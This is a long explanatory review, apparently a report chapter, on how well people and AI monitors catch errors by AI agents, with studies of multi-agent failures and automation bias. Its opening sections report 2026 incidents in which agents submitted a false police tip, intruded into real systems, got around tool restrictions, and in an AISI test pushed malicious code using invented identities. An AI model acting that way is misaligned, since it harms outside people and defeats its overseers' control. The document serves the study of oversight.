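Testers can tolerate errors because tests are supposed to have no live consequences, but several tests in 2026 had some. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until the company told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

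Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after the model submitted the form. That interval covers both finding the tip and reporting it. The authorities called it an "unacceptable" two-month delay, according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

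The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited a software flaw, reached restricted data or got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, and said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it could not complete the task as given. A test without refusals cannot reveal this behaviour. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI Agents*, writes that the company found the cases in a review begun in July and has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it is confident it can monitor its agents.

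More serious cases had emerged earlier. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations noticed the first three incidents at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*. Anthropic found those three by searching about 141,000 test-run transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar breach.

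That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found it in August, after assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity, but the reliability of that finding depends on how well one Claude model can recognise misconduct by another.

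AISI noticed its own incident much sooner. In July 2026 it ran 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten of the tests, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 tests that used Claude Mythos 5. The other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval.

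The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

| Incident | What brought it to light | Time from the action to discovery or notification |
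|---|---|---|
| Intrusion during an Anthropic test, January 2026 | Staff assembling transcripts for METR | At least six months to discovery |
| False police tip, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic's review of model activity | 81 days until the police were told |
| AISI's cyber tests, from 25 July 2026 | A general security alert | Up to three days to the alert, then at most an hour to stop the runs |

AISI's two intervals show why it helps to time noticing and stopping separately. A stop control that works within an hour is of little use during the three days before anyone knows to use it. The most effective overseer in this incident was a maintainer of the software project, who was not part of the test. The maintainer reviewed the malicious code and refused to accept it, despite pressure from the false identities. This ordinary approval gate worked, but one success is weak evidence of how often such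 gates would work. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases.

AISI is now adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system of this kind that the company has already deployed. A classifier checks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, who doesn't have to react quickly because the agent has already been stopped. This arrangement is better suited to a test, which can be abandoned with little harm, than to a hospital.

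### From test results to control in use

A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it will be in ordinary use. AISI's conditions probably made misconduct more likely. The filters were off, nobody had explicitly told the agents not to deceive people, and faulty instructions led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Yet some agents went beyond what they were allowed to do even when they had everything they needed. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent may behave worse than it would at work if it thinks it is in a game, or better if it suspects a test.

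Tests can also put an upper limit on how often a fault occurs, if the test cases resemble the real ones. When *n* independent runs produce no fault, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A clean result on the insurer's 200 old claims would still allow an error rate of up to 1.5 percent, or 90 wrong settlements a night. Lowering the limit to one a night would take about 18,000 claims without an error. Even that test would not cover the garage chain's new invoice layout, which appears in none of the old claims.

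Some parts of oversight are well suited to laboratory testing. Testers can check whether a spending cap holds, refuse an agent's request and see whether it stops, or stage a violation and time the alarm. They can also run these tests on a fleet of agents under a full night's load, although this costs more than scoring one agent on one task. But they need real people working through a realistic queue to measure what share of errors the two reviewers on duty catch, because a simulated reviewer catches whatever share its designer chose, as Turan's did.

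## Studies of agents working in groups

Most laboratory tests score one agent at a time, but an institution can divide a job among several, as the insurer did with its claims. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, found in mid-2026 that few organisations deliberately connected their agents. The main exception was coding tools that start extra agents to work on parts of a task in parallel.

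### Orchestrators and sub-agents

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a supervisor pattern, in which one model, the orchestrator, receives the goal, splits it into sub-tasks, sends each to a sub-agent and merges the results. The sub-agents may be different models or copies of the same one, and each works from the information the orchestrator passes on. In the alternative swarm pattern, the active agent hands control and the whole conversation to another agent, so less information is lost.

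A person can approve the work of such a group at several points.

| Approval point | What the person sees | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The sub-tasks, before work begins | A wrong detail in a later step |
| Each action | One command or payment | A sensible action based on an earlier mistake |
| Hand-off | The message from one agent to the next | Anything the message leaves out |
| Final report | The merged result | The steps behind it, including irreversible ones |

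*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that these should be treated as separate kinds of oversight. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command, and a request for approval that arrives after an irreversible action is only a notification. According to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), most existing systems show people the final answer or, at best, a simple list of planned steps. The paper proposes a diagram that users can edit, with boxes for sub-tasks and arrows for the data passing between them.

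The orchestrator may also control what reaches a person. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which a sub-agent sends any request for human input to the orchestrator, which decides whether to pass it on. An orchestrator that has misunderstood the task could then hold back a question that would have exposed the misunderstanding. The design also includes checkpoints fixed in advance, which are safer in this respect because they don't depend on the orchestrator's judgement.

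Limits set at the start of a task can also weaken as the work proceeds. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026), a position paper, calls this "constraint drift". For example, a manager may tell an orchestrator to draft letters but not send them, and the orchestrator may omit that instruction when it summarises the job for a sub-agent. The paper analyses how this can happen but does not measure how often it does. European law offers little guidance on where a person should oversee such a system, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the practical meaning of human oversight as an open question when an orchestrator delegates to sub-agents.

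### A booking in which every step looks right

Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two agents arranging a business trip. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney the following week, to attend a named conference, and two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, but the summary gives no departure airport or cabin class because the contractor mentioned neither. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

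A reviewer who checked all four points could still have missed the mistake. The plan to book a flight and a hotel was right, the hand-off matched the contractor's request, the ticket resembled the company's other tickets, and the final report listed a flight, a hotel and the correct dates. To spot the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to know where the contractor was travelling from, and nothing on the screen would have prompted them to check.

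The proposed remedy is to replace free text with a form that has required fields. If the departure airport is blank, the booking agent can't proceed until someone fills it in. This works for gaps that the form's designer foresaw. It works less well between companies, because each side may interpret a field such as "deadline" differently.

### How groups fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems in 1,642 traces, the step-by-step records of agents' runs. The traces came from seven frameworks for building groups of agents, which failed on 41 to 86.7 percent of their tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types, and about 44 percent of failures concerned the design of the system, such as agents repeating finished steps. Another 32 percent involved poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or drifting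 from the task. This group includes the booking agent's mistake, carrying on without asking for clarification, which accounted for 6.8 percent of all failures. The remaining 24 percent were failures to verify the work properly.

These shares describe failed work, so they don't show which faults cause failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer models and compared successful runs with failed ones. Verification failures strongly predicted that a run would fail, but repetition did not. It appeared in 71 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. A supervisor who set an alarm for repeated steps would therefore have interrupted a larger share of that model's successful runs than of its failed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later classification, can't offer this comparison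 because it also draws only on runs that ended in a wrong answer.

In another experiment, Cemri and colleagues added a check of the result against the overall goal and reported a gain of 15.6 percent. Their claim that better models alone will not solve the problem is conjecture. They tested models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the failure rates they measured are out of date, although the types of failure may well persist.

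Early mistakes seem especially damaging. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak on a chain of three agents, in which one planned, one carried out the plan and one criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This is a reason to focus limited human attention on the plan, even though approving it leaves later details unchecked.

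### When more agents help

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and models from three companies. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. Groups with an orchestrator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of group did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning task where each step depended on the one before. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time.

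The experiment supports central checking. From execution traces, the researchers estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold in groups whose members worked separately, and 4.4-fold in groups with an orchestrator that checked results before combining them. The larger figure doesn't mean that 17 times as many wrong answers reached the user.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) seems to point the other way. In its experiments, errors spread quickly through groups connected by a hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. The paper models errors like an infection, which grows at first when

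*β* × *ρ* > *δ*,

where *β* is the rate at which an error passes along one connection, *δ* is the rate at which agents correct errors, and *ρ* measures how densely the group is connected. For one hub exchanging messages with nine sub-agents, *ρ* is 3. The error then grows unless agents correct it at more than three times the rate at which it passes along a single connection.

The two findings may be compatible. An orchestrator can stop an error if it checks each agent's work, but it spreads the error to every agent if it only passes the work along. Neither experiment varied how carefully the orchestrator checked, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the orchestrator is a good place to require human approval.

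### Groups that run for days

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same roles, the same starting resources and the same rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could die from lack of energy, and they voted on proposals to change their town. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

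| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Theft, violence and arson |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little |
| All four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off |

A single measure of safety can miss other problems. The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent pleaded for credits while the ledger showed that it still had some. Its agents cast 98 percent of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. Akkil and colleagues classify anything above 85 percent as rubber-stamping, though they note that the volume of voting suggests real engagement. The approval rate alone cannot show whether agents are rubber-stamping proposals, and the same is true of human reviewers.

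The study also checked an AI monitor's flags against the logs. The monitor flagged 28 suspected deceptions in the mixed town, of which 12 were real according to the logs, and 16 in the Gemini town, of which five were real. Some of the false alarms involved agents that had truthfully reported another agent's theft or arson.

Agents also behaved differently when they lived with agents running other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions when living together, but in 0.4 percent in the mixed town. This suggests that testing a model alone, or among its own copies, is a poor guide to how it will behave in a mixed group. The evidence is limited because the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The company that built the platform also ran the study, and it used cheaper models. It reported numbers from one run per town, although it found broadly similar outcomes in repeat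 runs.

A less controlled case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025, while four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude model then created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, more than eight hours each. People repeatedly told them that it did not exist, but they stopped only when a person stepped in. Reid and colleagues blame the agents' stored memories and shared files, which kept restoring the false belief.

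For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had memory, email and chat accounts in a live laboratory. The paper's ten case studies illustrate weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but the study was exploratory and cannot measure how common they are.

### What a second AI check is worth

If people cannot read all of a model's output, a second model can check it. This helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that models sometimes do, and larger studies have measured how often.

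*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice test and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first test and 60 percent on the second. Random choice would have produced 13 and 33 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlated errors in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

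Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of checkers. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation *φ* of 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. By a standard formula, *k* such judges are worth

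*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*]

independent ones, so the nine were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independence would have predicted fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single model 71.8 percent.

The same figures give the value of one extra check. If two models each err with probability *p*, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

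*p* + *φ* × (1 − *p*).

Kohli's models erred on about 32 percent of items, which makes the chance 59 percent that a second model errs on an item the first got wrong. If the models' errors were independent, that chance would be 32 percent.

Shared errors could matter even more when mistakes are rare. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly approves or refuses 2 percent of its 6,000 claims, and a second model with the same error rate makes its own yes-or-no decision on each. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on two or three claims a night. With a correlation of 0.39, both would be wrong on about 48, and because the two models would agree on those claims, no reviewer would be alerted. This is an extrapolation, since Kohli measured the correlation on ambiguous sentences, where the models made many errors, and it may be lower on routine claims.

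A second model has shown some benefit when it reviews finished work rather than answering the same question again. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models review 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the work plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7 percent. But two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weak outside model did no better than the writing model reviewing its own work. The study was small, had a single author, and excluded some unreliable records.

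A panel of AI judges may benefit more from outside evidence than from another model's opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), researchers replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal, and the panel became more accurate. All of the gain came from closely split votes, where one vote could change the result, but only 199 of the panel's 569 errors occurred there. In the rest, the majority was wrong by too wide a margin for one better vote to correct.

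### Separating acting from checking

Dividing work among agents can make errors easier to stop, even if the checker is no more perceptive than the agent it checks. Organisations have long required one employee to request a payment and another to release it, and Reid and colleagues argue for extending this separation of duties to agents. If the agent that settles a claim has no access to the bank account, its errors cannot move money until another agent or a person releases the payment. This handoff provides a chance to intervene that is missing when a single agent does everything.

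The arrangement fails if the second agent simply obeys the first. An agent without permission asks another that has it, and the second treats the request as authorised, which security specialists call a confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than the agent that delegated to it. Ordinary software can enforce such limits. In *Emergence World*, an agent could vote only at the town hall, and the program blocked attempts from elsewhere regardless of what the agent wrote.

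Experiments support part of this case, because central checking and a final check against the goal both improved results. The claim that separate permissions make a group easier for people to control so far rests on analysis based on experience with human organisations. Products already use automated reviewers in this way, and their usage records provide a more direct test.

### Who can still stop the system

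Separate permissions are easiest to enforce when one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in August 2026, distinguish three tiers by the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Who can stop agents | What lies beyond their reach |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation can stop the whole group | Sub-agents it has lost track of |
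| Several organisations work under shared rules | Each can stop its own agents; the shared platform can block others where the rules allow | Other organisations' internal systems and commitments already made |
| Open environments | Each organisation can stop its own agents | Everyone else's agents |

Even a single organisation may not be able to stop all its agents. If someone shuts down an orchestrator, its sub-agents may keep running unnoticed. At the insurer, a payment agent could keep working through its queue after the orchestrator had stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown signal down to the sub-agents, giving each sub-agent a time limit, and capping how many can run at once.

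When agents work under shared rules, stopping one may not undo what it has done. Suppose a buyer's agent orders the wrong parts from a supplier's agent. The buyer can switch off its agent in seconds, but the order stands until the supplier agrees to cancel it or a dispute procedure overturns it. Neither company can see the full record, because each keeps its own logs.

Open environments have no central authority to appeal to. An organisation can withdraw its own agent or refuse to deal with another agent, as the software maintainer did when an agent in AISI's test submitted malicious code. Any wider response depends on voluntary standards and collective action.

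The tiers are an analytical framework and do not measure how often control fails in each. They help identify agents that an institution could easily overlook. For example, if a customer replies to an insurer's claims system through a personal AI assistant, the system now includes an agent that the insurer cannot inspect or switch off, though the insurer may still believe that it governs every agent in the system.

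## Experiments on people who review AI decisions

An organisation that can stop its agents still needs someone to notice when it should. Researchers measure this by planting errors and counting how many a reviewer catches.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts, where a coding agent displays a command for approval before running it. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it concerned. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

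The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated reviewer that checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
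| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human reviewer would have been most useful for the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The testers blocked only six of these, about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked. Adding human review to auto mode would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People and auto mode seem to have had trouble with the same commands, much as two AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

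Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is fairly direct evidence of approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have approved quickly from the start.

Fatigue also accounts for only a small part of the failure. If the early rate had lasted all session, testers would have blocked about 17 percent of the commands instead of 13.6 percent. Even when fresh, they were below the 20 percent floor of Turan's simulated reviewer. At a detection rate of 13.6 percent, the invented company's reviewers would stop one or two of the ten dangerous requests that reach them each day.

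Anthropic used the result to justify making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, starting on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company has a commercial interest in agents that work for longer without interruption. It did not publish how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer can reach a high detection rate by refusing a lot of commands.

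The setting may also have made people seem less careful than they are. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little reason to study a command that would wipe a disposable environment. Developers may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully they check them. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

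### Rare faults and common ones

People did much better in a browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about 66 percent of threats, nearly five times the testers' rate, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which analyses 409,000 decisions. About 34 percent of the game's commands were threats, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

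This difference in how rare threats are matters even for a perfectly rational reviewer. If a needless block and a missed threat are equally bad, a reviewer in the game would be justified in blocking a command when the evidence is about twice as likely to appear with a threat as with a safe command, but at the invented company it would have to be 719 times as likely. The game also differed in that players knew threats were coming and learned of each mistake at once, because the game froze for a few seconds.

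The players' vigilance also led them to block safe commands. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears out a project's build files 45 percent of the time. Seven percent of players approved everything.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Participants who set standing rules beforehand blocked less. Of those approving every action, 79 percent refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the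 user was travelling, but only 12 percent stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Some who allowed the call may have noticed that nobody had requested it and still welcomed it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care doctors check 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a significant error. One draft treated a child's dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35 to 45 percent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least 65 percent missed its error. At least a fifth of the doctors must therefore have edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so a hospital could not rely on edits as proof of careful review. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds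 of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of items that were bad | Share of bad items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| Biro and colleagues | Doctors | 22% | 33% |
| scalex.dev | Game players | 34% | 66% |
| Yan | People outside the software industry | 39% | 60% |

Reviewers caught more in the experiments where bad items were more common. That fits the theory, and Biro and colleagues suggest that their doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. But the tasks also differed in difficulty, so the pattern is weak evidence on its own. A 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect because it varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters who had the better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse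 than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### Errors that do not show at the gate

Some errors are hard to catch because the request contains too little information. Players of the browser game missed only 12 percent of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35 percent of those that tried to access files outside the task, such as stored login credentials. They did worst on a command that runs a script with a familiar name, approving it 65 percent of the time. The name doesn't show what the script does, but the agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included a line that sent data to an outside address, and most players apparently didn't read it.

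In other cases the context was missing altogether. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays the file containing a user's shell settings. That file is harmless on some computers but contains secret keys on others. Players could not tell from the prompt which kind it was, so more attention would not have helped. scalex.dev acknowledges that several of the game's prompts were ambiguous in this way.

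*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) varied how visible the error was. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes faulty code that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily identified the faults that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it. The fruit-fly researchers faced a similar problem when an agent's shortcut produced an answer within tolerance.

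Reviewers' own impressions don't reliably show whether this is happening. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, including the one that let through the most overreach. Of the doctors in Biro's study, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent considered its drafts safe to use. Several people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they had recognised a lapse only when something visibly went wrong. One said that an article the AI had invented "snapped me out of it".

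### Wrong advice and experienced readers

Rarity and missing context are weaker explanations for missed errors when errors are common and the reviewer can see the whole image. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists under those conditions. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a category on the standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

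| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns measures automation bias, but it also includes any help that readers got from correct suggestions. If the rates held across the 40 test images, the inexperienced readers were right about 62 percent of the time, the moderately experienced 64 percent and the very experienced 71 percent. The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time, so only the very experienced readers did as well as the system they were checking.

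Experience made an even bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. With only nine readers in all, each group was very small.

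An AI system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also reviews, the median detection rate for cancers the AI failed to flag was 71 percent when the readers worked unaided and 39 percent when they used the AI. A missing alert is particularly hard to guard against because nothing prompts the reader to question it.

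The problem may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors were less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Knowing about the hazard may not be enough to avoid it. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received erroneous suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped somewhat.

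Other experiments found weaker effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors examining tissue samples, found an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but seemed to make it more severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

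### Knowledge of AI and deference to it

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects deference to it in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their own answer.

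People switched 23 percent of the time overall. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people with a little knowledge may think they understand the technology without recognising its limits. If so, a short introductory course could make reviewers more deferential. But this is speculative, because the survey compared people with different backgrounds and did not test the effect of training.

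Other results suggest that people were responding sensibly. They switched answers more often when the aid had undergone "extensive testing and training", and those who had done well in the practice task deferred to the AI less. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it may be reasonable to take advice after seeing an obscured aircraft for only seven seconds, and some switches corrected mistakes. Among people who had done poorly in the practice task, the share of switches that were right rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

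The samples were representative of the public in most of the countries, and of city dwellers in China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary people are a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would do this work, but they did not test any such personnel. Their respondents also had no commanders or other sensors, and no lives were at stake.

### Overriding the AI for the wrong reasons

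An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found the opposite of blind deference, but oversight still failed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that following this AI might lead them to discriminate.

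The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality, partly because people overrode it in favour of the applicants they already preferred.

Yet these overseers often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when its advice is good. An override rate of around 45 percent would look like vigorous oversight in an annual report, but the overrides did not target the discriminatory recommendations.

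The payment scheme may partly explain this. Participants earned more if their chosen applicants did well at arithmetic or repaid more money, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. They earned nothing for resisting discrimination. But real employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

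### When people improve on the AI

Reviewers do sometimes make a system better, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined when. They pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their yardstick was Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores.

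A *g* of −0.23 thus means that the combination did worse by a little under a quarter of the typical spread in scores.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. In both, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People alone were right on 81 percent of bird pictures, and on 90 percent with the AI's help. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, and the combination reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the pooled results, telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its advice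 made no significant difference.

This is a problem for institutions that adopt an AI because it outperforms their staff, since having staff make the final decision tended to lower accuracy in those conditions. A reviewer who introduces several trivial errors and prevents one disaster may still be well worth having, but the meta-analysis could not show this because average accuracy counts every mistake the same. Also, in most of its experiments, people received advice on their own decisions, which is a different task from approving an agent's action.

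The overall loss may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. However, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their analysis and found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

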